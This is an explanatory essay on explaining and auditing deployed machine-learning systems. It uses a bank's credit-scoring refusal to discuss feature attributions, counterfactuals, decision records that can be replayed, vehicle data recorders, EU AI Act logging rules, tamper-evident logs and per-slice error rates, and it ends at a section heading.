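# Explaining machine-learning systems in operation: contesting decisions, investigating accidents and learning from new data

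## When a deployed model has to be explained, and to whom

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit past cases. The model can then produce outputs for new cases, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a label for an object in a camera image. Many models combine so many numbers in such complicated ways that nobody can tell by inspection why an input led to a particular output. Engineers call these models opaque, or black boxes. Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods for making models and their outputs understandable to people.

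Much of XAI serves developers who are still building a model. Explanations are still needed after release, when people dispute decisions, investigate accidents and retrain the model on data from its use. The provider is the organisation that builds the system and puts it on the market. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, uses it on real cases. The affected person is someone the operator makes a decision about or someone the system harms, and may never use the system.

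### One refusal and four questions

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank's credit-scoring model as its running example. The model estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. One applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model estimates her risk at 0.8, and the bank refuses her.

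An applicant refused by a bank wants to know whether the refusal rests on a mistake and, if not, what would change the decision. The bank's reviewer, who can override the model's score, has to decide whether to trust it for this applicant, and may know things about her that the model was never given. A regulator wants to know whether the model treats people of different ages or origins lawfully across all applications, so one applicant's score is of little use. The developer is looking for a fault in the data or the training, because the same fault will produce other wrong refusals. A printout of every number in the model might help the developer, but it wouldn't answer the applicant's questions.

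The applicant and the reviewer need a local explanation, an account of why the model gave a particular output. The regulator mostly needs a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves over all its inputs. The developer needs both.

Safety engineers have listed the occasions on which such questions come up. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, writes for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, whose guidance deals with showing that autonomous systems are safe enough to use. Ward separates development from operation and names four occasions in operation:

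- normal operation, for example when a diagnostic tool advises a doctor and an explanation may be compulsory;
- cases in which people know that the model under-performs, where an explanation lets someone contest the output;
- the investigation of an accident or incident, where local explanations help to discover why the system decided as it did;
- run-time improvement, when developers improve the model as it meets new data and situations.

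McDermid, Jia and colleagues, also at York, describe in more detail who needs explanations and why in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021). They distinguish six purposes. Clarity is the general wish to understand, and the other five depend on it. Compliance means meeting the law and good practice, and confidence is about whether to act on an output. Consent and control includes cases such as a driver who must take the wheel back from an automated car. Challenge means disputing an output, and continual improvement means making the system better. They then match people to purposes and say when each explanation is needed.

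| Who | Situation | Purpose | When | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving the system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global |
| Provider | Deploying the system | Confidence, compliance, some continual improvement | Before deployment | Global |
| End user, such as a driver | Using the service | Challenge, consent and control | With the output | Local |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Deciding with the system's support | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the output | Local and global |
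| Affected person | Receiving the decision | Challenge | With the output | Local |
| Accident investigator | Investigating an accident or incident | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | Afterwards | Local and global |

The bank's reviewer counts as an expert user. McDermid and colleagues also discuss insurers, lawyers and courts. They call the whole scheme indicative because it is based on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they would welcome an empirical check.

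The scheme doesn't fully fit the loan case. Its table has the affected person receive an explanation together with the decision, but elsewhere the paper says that a challenge calls for a local explanation after the output. It adds that a court may also want a global explanation, to see whether the model showed systematic bias. The refused applicant may therefore need a second explanation, which may have to cover more than her own case. Developers hardly figure in the scheme because the paper deliberately concentrates on people outside development, so York's fourth occasion appears only as a purpose that providers and investigators share.

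### Attribution and counterfactuals

A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for the output. A very common way to compute the shares is with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings. The calculation starts from the base value, which is the average output when nothing about the case is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the size of a change can depend on the order, the calculation averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

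Two features are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average risk over all applicants is 0.40. The risk is 0.50 if the bank knows only that an applicant has a low income, 0.60 if it knows only about the two defaults, and 0.90 if it knows both. If income is added first, it contributes 0.10 and the defaults then contribute 0.40. If the defaults are added first, they contribute 0.20 and income then contributes 0.30. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 0.20 and the defaults 0.30, which brings the base value of 0.40 to 0.90. Tajouri and colleagues give their applicant the same two shares, but her stable job also takes off 0.10, so her total is 0.80.

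For *n* features the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. With two features both weights are one half, hence the plain average above. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Twenty features already require more than a million values of v, so in practice software estimates the shares.

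Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit additively has three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature does not lose credit when the model changes so that it contributes as much as before or more. This result does not fix the shares by itself, because someone still has to choose what "knowing nothing" means. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that existing methods compare the case with different reference groups and that the shares vary accordingly. If the applicant above is compared with other people who have two recent defaults, instead of with all applicants, the base value becomes 0.60, income gets the remaining 0.30 and the defaults get nothing. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, so a bank that reports one ought to report the reference group too.

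Averaging the absolute values of local attributions over many cases gives a global ranking of features. McDermid and colleagues show why a regulator might want one. They compared two neural networks that predict from intensive-care records whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The networks were 86.5 and 87.1 per cent accurate. The comparison used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input. It assigned almost no importance to ethnicity, gender and age in one network, and more to age and gender in the other. They warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since blinding a model to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. A regulator could still use the rankings to ask the provider about a difference that the accuracy figures do not show.

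A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a refused applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Software finds such an explanation by searching for the input closest to the real one that yields a different output. Somebody has to define "close", and Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ between individuals. One applicant can easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to get a better-paid job.

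The usefulness of a counterfactual depends on what the person wants to do with it. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) imagines a 55-year-old applicant whom the bank would have accepted at 50. This counterfactual is worthless as recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. But it may be very valuable for contestability, the ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it reviewed, because it is evidence of age discrimination. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes applicants who contest a refusal as maintaining that they would have repaid the loan, and argues that they need other kinds of evidence besides explanations of the model. Attributions and counterfactuals can both mislead in a dispute.

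### Models that people can read

Some models need neither tool. Rudin prints one in full. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm learned these rules from data on Broward County, Florida. On those data, their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that takes more than 130 factors and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

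Rudin argues from such cases that high-stakes work should use only readable models wherever an equally good one exists. Her main concern is faithfulness, or how far an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. An after-the-fact explanation of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the original everywhere could replace it. It may also reproduce the outputs through a different calculation. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so a simple model built to imitate a risk score could rely on race even if the original model never received race as an input. Complexity also makes clerical errors more likely. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has roughly a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

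Safety is another argument for interpretable models. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) measures a model's safety by its maximum deviation, the largest possible difference between its outputs and those of a reference model. One can compute this maximum exactly for decision trees and for linear and additive models.

The COMPAS comparison is evidence against secrecy at least as much as against complexity, because Rudin notes that COMPAS did not come out of machine learning and that, going by its documentation, anyone could read it if the vendor published it. She also argues more broadly that complex models seldom do much better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, which is the kind of data most loan applications contain. She reports that on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed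 by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

McDermid and colleagues disagree with a general rule in favour of readable models, which they write are less powerful than many alternatives and might fail at the task itself. They doubt that drivers of automated vehicles would get much from an explanation given as the car acts. They write that a more powerful model "might be justifiable" if investigators can still analyse it after an incident. They are right to hedge, because their argument depends on that analysis being faithful enough to rely on.

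Much of this disagreement depends on whether a readable model would perform worse on the task in question, which a developer can test. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) advises developers to build a readable alternative, compare it, and turn to after-the-fact explanation only if performance drops substantially. Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. This seems a modest demand for a credit model, and a bank that has not made the comparison has little basis for claiming that a readable model would be less accurate. The case for a black box is much stronger when the task is finding pedestrians in camera images.

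Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even accurate models need to be explained, because outcomes also depend on how people use the models' output. Some philosophers would instead drop the demand for explanation if the model is accurate enough. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who saw the output of a system with 86 per cent accuracy scored 53.9 per cent, and those who did not see it scored 55.5 per cent, because participants who disagreed with the system mostly kept their own answer. Buijsman concedes that showing people attributions or counterfactuals has brought little or no improvement in studies of this kind. A few explanations that researchers designed for a specific task, to make the output easier to check, did better.

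### A record, an explanation and a justification

Now suppose that the two defaults belong to another customer with the same name. The bank's file correctly records that the model received "two recent defaults", gave a score of 0.8 and led to a refusal. The attribution correctly shows that the defaults raised the score more than anything else did. The refusal is still indefensible, because the applicant has never defaulted.

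The file records what happened, and the attribution explains why the model gave its output, but the bank has no justification for refusing her. Conversely, a refusal may be right because the applicant would have defaulted, even though the model relied on an irrelevant correlation.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) builds this separation into its definition of an adequate record. The record must be true, and a reader must be able to use it to explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. A record can meet these conditions even if the decision was wrong. Brandes warns that readers read too much into official words, taking "accepted" to mean "true".

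XAI methods cannot supply the justification, as McDermid and colleagues explain. A feature carries weight in a model because it helped to produce accurate results during training. Whether a bank ought to judge people by that feature is a question about the choices people made when they selected the data and the objective, and those people are accountable for them. Justifying those choices requires a standard from outside the model. Górski notes that for consumer loans in the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. Someone else's defaults clearly fail that test, whatever their Shapley value. Górski interprets the legal right to an explanation as including a legal justification, but that interpretation is not yet settled.

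Sources use "justification" differently. The University of York's *Explainability* guidance lists "explain to justify" among the reasons for explaining a decision, which could suggest that explaining a decision justifies it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves "justification" for the use of a model on a whole population and treats disputes over single decisions separately. Both levels matter to an applicant refused by a bank, because the bank may have excellent grounds for scoring customers with the model but none for refusing that applicant.

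Muralidharan and Savulescu disagree that only people can justify decisions. They argue that fairness and contestability depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on its "justifiability", meaning its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. A system might well generate a sound argument for a refusal, but someone at the bank would still need to check that the premises hold for this applicant, adopt the argument as the bank's own and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

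Buijsman's proposal fits this division of labour. He asks for an explanation of the decision, which a person can give even if the model is opaque, as long as their grounds do not refer to the model. He therefore advises against systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, and a score that leads to refusal at a threshold is close to that. A reviewer who weighs the application herself can state her grounds, but she should write them down when she decides. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate account written afterwards from a rationalisation. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges reviewing a government agency's action must look to the grounds the agency invoked when it acted.

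## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

When a bank refuses an applicant, it has to save data about the software as well as the reviewer's grounds. A decision record is the data that the operator stores about one output: the inputs, the versions and settings in use, the output itself and what people then did. Much of the software data is soon lost because the applicant's income changes in the customer database, the developers release a new version, or a supplier switches the old one off. If the bank doesn't save the data when it makes the decision, it may be unable to recover it when the applicant complains.

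### The replay test

One way to test a record is to give it to a competent engineer who never worked on the system and cannot ask anyone who did. The engineer runs the stored model version on the stored inputs, which is called a replay, and compares the result with the stored output. The record passes if the two agree. This test is stricter than Brandes's definition of an adequate record, which also accepts a record that gives the reason nobody can re-derive the output.

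Writing the decision as a calculation shows what the record must contain. For the credit model,

z = g(x), y = f(z, s), and the bank refuses if y > t.

Here x is the raw input, such as the application form and the credit bureau's reply. The preprocessing code g turns x into the numbers z that the model f accepts, and f returns the score y. The random seed s is the starting number for any step that involves chance, and t is the threshold. A change in x, g, f, s or t can change the decision, so the record has to specify all five.

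For f, the bank has to keep the numbers that training adjusted as well as the source code that uses them.

Some fields are necessary because rerunning the model can't recover the information in them, such as which warnings the reviewer saw or whether she overrode the score. The table gives the full list for the loan case, assuming the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6.

| Field | In the loan case | What the bank cannot find out without it |
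|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Application form, credit bureau's full reply | Whether the data were about the right person |
| Processed inputs | Income 900, stable job, two recent defaults | Whether the preprocessing misread the raw data |
| Versions of preprocessing and model | Release numbers and the stored files | Whether the software has changed since |
| Threshold and other settings | Refuse above 0.6 | Why a given score led to a refusal |
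| Random seed | None, if the score involves no chance | Whether a different result is due to chance |
| Output and confidence | Risk of 0.8, with any margin of error | Whether the replay succeeded |
| Warnings shown | "Short credit history" | What the reviewer knew |
| Human action | Refusal confirmed, with her grounds | Whether a person considered the case |
| Synchronised time | Time of the score and of the refusal | Whether she saw the score before she decided |

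The bank needs to keep both the raw and the processed input. If it had kept only the processed values in the case where the defaults belonged to a namesake, the stranger would give the model "two recent defaults", get 0.8 again and accept the record. The bureau's original reply would expose the mistake because it contains the other customer's date of birth. If the bank had kept only the raw data and a replay gave a different score, the stranger could not easily tell whether the preprocessing or the model was responsible.

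Published lists of log fields are less thorough on this point. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, recommends logging the model version, the data the user submitted, the output, any human intervention and the time of each. It doesn't mention the processed values. That omission matters more for a credit model that works on figures derived from several databases than for a chatbot, whose input is mostly the text the user typed.

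"The same output" also needs a definition. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the last digits, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. If the bank refuses scores above 0.6, it would refuse the first and accept the second. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a report on certifying aircraft, trains and cars, lists floating-point effects among the concerns it leaves aside. A sensible rule is to require that the scores agree within a tolerance fixed in advance, perhaps a millionth of a point, and that the decisions match. If the original score was within that tolerance of the threshold, the stranger should report that rounding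 may have decided the case.

### Why a stored explanation cannot replace the record

A bank whose records pass the test doesn't need to compute an explanation when it makes a decision. It can restore the model later and calculate an attribution, search for a counterfactual, or use a method invented after the decision. An attribution also requires the reference group, so the bank should keep a dated copy of that dataset, along with the random seed if the software estimates the shares by sampling.

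A stored attribution isn't enough to work out what the model would have decided on a corrected input. The attribution for the refused applicant started from a risk of 0.40, added 0.20 for income and 0.30 for the two defaults, and subtracted 0.10 for the stable job. Suppose the bank kept only this attribution, and the applicant then proves that one of the defaults was not hers. In one possible model, a single default adds 0.25, so her corrected risk is 0.75 and the bank would still refuse her. In another, a single default adds nothing, so her risk falls to 0.50 and she gets the loan. Both models could have produced the same attribution for her original application. To find out which result applies to her, the bank has to run its original model on the corrected input.

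A reader who has only the four numbers also cannot check whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The software that produced it might have been faulty, or might have compared her with an odd reference group. With the model and the inputs, the reader could change the number of defaults and see whether the score moves as the attribution implies.

The record should still include any explanations that people saw, for the same reason it includes warnings. If the reviewer confirmed the refusal after reading that the defaults mattered most, that text is evidence about her decision even if it misdescribed the model. The trade-press list above includes "model reasoning", meaning how the model reached its decision, among the things to log. For a language model, an operator could easily end up logging the reasoning text that the model wrote before answering. That text is another output, and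 the operator would still need to check whether it describes what caused the answer.

### Recorders in aircraft, vehicles and robots

Unlike a credit decision, which has a clear beginning and end, the behaviour of a car or robot is continuous, so its designers have to choose which stretch of time to save. Many start from the flight data recorder, which keeps about the last 25 hours of readings such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. At 1,024 twelve-bit values a second, 25 hours of readings take up only about 140 megabytes.

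Guidance on automated driving from the University of York cites a proposal for a similar black box in cars and a recommendation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory that operators store key data streams before, during and after an accident. According to the guidance, the Law Commission paper containing that recommendation should have set out the requirements more fully. The guidance calls for vehicles to be able to account for what they perceived, planned and did. An operator could take these as the minimum to record.

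Regulators have so far required two narrower devices. The first, an event data recorder, saves a few seconds of readings such as speed and braking around a crash. EU law requires one in new cars and says the data must be anonymous. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator issued a rule to lengthen the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and increase the rate from two readings a second to ten. UN Regulation 157 requires the second device, a data storage system for automated driving, in cars with automated lane-keeping. It logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time, and the software version in use must be identifiable.

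After a collision, the event data recorder helps investigators establish how fast the car was going and when it braked, and the other device helps them establish whether the driver or the automated system was in control. Neither has to keep the camera images that the model received, so an investigator who has only these data cannot rerun the model on the images to find out why the car braked late. The manufacturer may have kept the images for its own purposes, but the investigation then depends on the manufacturer having chosen to do so.

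In 2017, the robotics researcher Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal status. They argued that it would be central to discovering why a robot had caused an accident, and that robots without one were unlikely to win public trust. Internal status matters because different causes can produce the same action. A care robot may stop because it has detected a person or because its battery is failing, and a log of the motors alone would look the same in both cases.

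IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for several groups, including accident investigators. For investigators, the requirements rise from documentation to an on-board recorder that also captures the system's decisions. A hospital buying a robot could write a minimum level into the contract. Meeting that level would not guarantee that investigators could replay a decision, because a recorder can log decisions without storing everything that went into them.

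An objective in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning comes closer to the replay test. EASA asks applicants for the means to record, and later retrieve, the operational data needed to explain how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. The guidance separates recording for routine safety monitoring from recording for accident investigation. Monitoring needs modest data from every flight, while an investigation needs detailed data from one flight, stored on a device that has survived the crash.

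### How much to keep, and what a trigger misses

Storing a credit model's records costs too little to justify a lender keeping incomplete ones. If one record takes 4 kB, a million decisions a year need 4 GB. The software may take more space than the decisions, since twelve releases a year at 500 MB each, including the libraries they depend on, come to 6 GB. Keeping a 1 MB scanned payslip for each applicant would add a terabyte, which is still cheap for a bank to store.

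By contrast, a car whose cameras and other sensors produce 1 GB a second generates 3.6 TB an hour. Storing 25 hours, as a flight recorder does, would take 90 TB. So the car writes to a buffer that continually overwrites its oldest data, and saves the contents only when something sets off a trigger. Keeping the 30 seconds before the trigger and the 10 seconds after it takes 40 GB. A thousand cars with one such event a day would still send the operator 40 TB daily, which gives the operator a reason to make triggers rare.

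The 40 seconds are enough for a replay only if they include the system's internal state at the start. Software that tracks a cyclist combines each new image with its estimate from earlier ones. If the stranger starts the clip without that earlier estimate, the software may place the cyclist somewhere other than where it did in the vehicle for the first few seconds. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970 on AI logging, lists snapshots of model state among the things a log can contain. A vehicle recorder should save a snapshot at regular intervals, so that the buffer always begins with one.

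Triggers miss some of the most important events. A common trigger for event data recorders is a change in the car's speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h and the two move on together, the car slows by 40 × 75 / 1,875, or 1.6 km/h, which is far too little to activate the recorder. Some cars have another trigger that would detect this collision, such as the release of a bonnet designed to protect pedestrians, but a car without one might save no data about it.

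A trigger that depends on the model's own perception leaves a worse gap, because it can miss the model's perception errors. If the model never detects a pedestrian, it doesn't brake hard, issue a warning or report low confidence, so none of these can start the recording. The saved recording may also begin too late. If a car misjudged its lane two minutes before a collision, it will have overwritten the relevant images by the time of impact. Near misses often leave no record, although they are more frequent than crashes and could reveal the same fault.

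The ISO/IEC draft's triggers for logging go beyond crashes to include software errors, outlying inputs, suspected attacks, signs of model drift and human interventions. The draft also allows the frequency of logging to vary, for example to rise during a cyberattack. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

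An operator can reduce the gaps by combining several kinds of recording. A continuous log of detected objects, planned path and commands might need only 100 kB a second, or 360 MB an hour, which is one ten-thousandth of the full stream. This log cannot be used to rerun the perception model, but it would cover the two minutes before the collision. The operator can also record full clips at random, say one a week from each car. Because no trigger selects these clips, they are the only full recordings that help estimate how often the triggers fail to fire.

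Designers also have to decide whether a system should overwrite old data, stop recording or stop operating when its memory is full. Stopping operation may be right for a credit model, since an applicant can wait an hour, but a car on a motorway has to keep operating at least until it can pull over safely. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as a full memory.

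### What EU law requires, and from when

The AI Act makes logging a design requirement for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and help the operator monitor the system's use. These purposes don't include resolving an individual applicant's dispute, so a bank could have logs that satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to reconstruct its decision to refuse that applicant.

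Article 12 requires specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for faces. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These records help someone whom the system wrongly matched, although they need not include the model version or the threshold. They help much less when the system missed someone, because the operator does not have to keep inputs that produced no match.

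Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. According to aai-institute's *Record keeping*, Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for operators.

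Six months is short when people often have several years to bring a civil claim. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" could justify a longer period for credit decisions, and a bank would be unwise to rely on the minimum. The Act also requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. That documentation describes the system but need not include a working copy, so a court might have a description of the model but no version that can still be run.

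These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists directly, including credit scoring. The later date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Article 12 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, whose recording duties come from the vehicle and aviation rules.

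The logging standard is also still unfinished. National bodies voted on the ISO/IEC draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final-draft stage, while the European companion had only just gone out for comment. According to Smith, the international text supplies the technical content, and the European text refers to it and maps it onto the Act. A provider that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement.

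In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will then review each standard before listing it. A commercial catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft gives June 2027 as the publication date of its European edition. If that date holds, providers of credit models will have about half a year between publication and the start of their duties. They would do better to design their records now to pass the replay test, which doesn't depend on the final wording.

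Even a finished standard will let providers decide much of what they log. The ISO/IEC draft bases the choice of events to log mainly on risk, and requires traceability between events only where it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the purpose and technically feasible. It also requires the provider to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. An auditor can at least ask for that justification, and a provider that chose not to log processed inputs would have to defend the choice.

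### Protecting the record and deleting it

The operator usually holds the record of its own disputed decision, and so has both the means and sometimes a motive to alter it. One protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry in a log can include the fingerprint of the one before:

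hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function. If the bank later changes record 500, then h₅₀₀ and every fingerprint after it no longer match. The bank could recalculate the whole chain, so it should deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every day. An outsider who holds yesterday's value can detect a change to anything recorded before then.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators with full access to hash and sign the model's weights and datasets. If an operator records the model's hash with each decision, an outsider can later confirm that the stored file is the one that produced the score. A version number alone is weaker evidence, because someone could replace the file without changing its version number.

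Hashing shows that a record has not changed since it entered the chain, but it does not detect data that were false from the start, such as the namesake's defaults, or decisions that the system never logged. The bank can look for missing decisions by comparing the log with another source, such as the refusal letters it sent.

Every extra field also creates a privacy risk. A complete credit record contains income, debts and family circumstances, and a vehicle's cameras film bystanders. The ISO/IEC draft allows operators to limit the content or retention of logs for privacy reasons, but the documentation must justify these limits. For the credit model, the replay test justifies keeping what the calculation used, but not bank statements that neither the model nor the reviewer consulted. The vehicle's overwriting buffer saves space and also protects bystanders, because it erases most images within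 a minute.

Nobody may alter the chain, so the usual way to allow deletion is to keep the personal data outside it and put only a fingerprint of each record inside. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and the chain remains intact. The bank should also add a random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise somebody could try likely combinations of name, birth date and income until one produced the right fingerprint.

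When a dispute begins, the bank has to suspend deletion for that case, and EU data protection law permits it to keep data it needs for legal claims. The bank must also keep each version of the model runnable for as long as it keeps records of that version's decisions, even after a new version replaces it. If the bank keeps records for three years and a version made its last decision on 31 March, that version has to remain runnable until 31 March three years later.

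### How replays fail

Many systems look up the applicant's data in a live database and log only her customer number, so the original inputs are lost when the database is updated. Suppose she complains eight months later, by which time her income has risen from 900 to 1,400. The replay fetches the new figure and returns a risk of 0.55, below the threshold. The reviewer may wrongly conclude that the model malfunctioned, when it had correctly processed the old income. Copying the values into the record prevents this, as does using a database that can return them as they stood when the decision was made.

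Preprocessing causes trouble because teams often give version numbers only to the model. For example, a bank's code might originally enter zero when an applicant leaves the income field blank, and a developer might later change this to the average income. Replaying an earlier decision would then give a lower risk, even though the model file and the raw inputs were identical. If the bank had stored the processed values, whoever replayed the decision would immediately see zero in the original run and the average in the replay.

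Clocks that disagree can distort the delay between logged events or reverse their order. If a car's camera clock runs 200 milliseconds behind its brake clock, the car may appear to have reacted slowly to a pedestrian when it braked at once. At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in that time. In a bank, a reviewer whose computer is two minutes behind the provider's server will seem to have confirmed a refusal before the score existed. The ISO/IEC draft recommends timestamps and requires them to be accurate enough for the type of event. It also calls for some means of determining the time zone. If the log also records each clock's measured offset from a common reference, an investigator can correct the times afterwards.

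A retired model may no longer run even if someone kept the file, because the program may depend on a library that is no longer available or on hardware that the operator has sold. Storing the model and its libraries in one package, called a container, solves much of the problem but doesn't remove the dependence on hardware.

An operator that rents its model from a provider has less control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm that uses another company's language model to advise clients. The firm can save its logs and prompts and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. Someone who has only inputs and outputs is in an even weaker position, because the provider may update the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard reliably proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. A contract can help by requiring the provider to announce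 changes, attach a version identifier to each output, and either keep old versions available or perform replays on request.

Some models would fail the test even then, because their output is partly random and the provider does not reveal the seed. The stranger can run the same input a hundred times and find that, say, 70 of the outputs recommend refusal. That is evidence of how the model tends to behave, but it does not confirm what the model produced on the day. The record therefore has to contain the full original output and, for agents, which act over many steps, the results of each step.

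The bank will discover most of these failures only if it tries some replays before a dispute forces it to. It could draw 50 old records at random every quarter and have someone outside the team replay them. If all 50 replays succeed, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of the records in that pool would fail. The sample should include the oldest records the bank must still keep, since their software is most likely to have stopped working.

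## Finding and declaring the cases where the model performs badly

A bank that can reconstruct single decisions can also check thousands of them together to find where its model tends to go wrong. An average error rate does not show this. A credit model that is wrong in 5 per cent of all cases may be wrong far more often about people who have just become self-employed, and both the reviewer and the applicant would want to know that.

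### Error rates by slice

A slice is a subset of cases that someone can describe, such as night-time images or applicants under 25. To measure a model's performance on a slice, the operator selects cases that fit the description and have a known true outcome, then counts the model's errors.

Suppose the bank tests its model on 2,400 past loans and finds 120 errors, or 5 per cent. It then divides the borrowers into 40 occupational groups of 60. In one group, the recently self-employed, the model is wrong 9 times, or 15 per cent. Sixty cases are few, so the bank calculates a 95 per cent Wilson interval, which is a range of true error rates that fit the count reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n cases, the interval is

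[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Here it runs from about 8 to 26 per cent. The whole interval lies above 5 per cent, which looks decisive.

But the bank noticed this slice because it was the worst of 40. If the true error rate were 5 per cent everywhere, the probability that any one slice of 60 had nine or more errors would be about 0.0028. The probability that at least one of 40 slices did would be 1 − (1 − 0.0028)⁴⁰, or about 11 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of slices searched, which gives 0.00125. Nine errors don't meet that cut-off, although ten would. The Wilson interval recalculated at this stricter level is roughly 5.5 to 35 per cent, which still just excludes 5 per cent. However, the Wilson formula is an approximation, and with so few expected errors the exact probability is more reliable.

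Nine errors therefore justify further testing but are a weak basis for an announcement. The next step is to test the same slice on new cases. The bank is then testing one slice instead of searching 40, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. In 200 new cases it would expect about 10 errors if the true rate is 5 per cent and about 30 if it is 15. The new rate will probably be below 15 per cent even if the weakness is real, because chance usually inflates the error rate of the worst of 40 slices. Where an error could kill someone, the operator should act on the suspicion while it collects the new cases.

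Counting errors also requires knowing the correct outcomes, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its 2,400 loans therefore include no wrongful refusals, which are the errors that applicants contest. To estimate those, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse. The count also misses any weakness specific to a group that the bank's records do not identify. If its files do not show when a customer became self-employed, the bank cannot count errors separately for the slice described above.

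### Searching for slices nobody suspected

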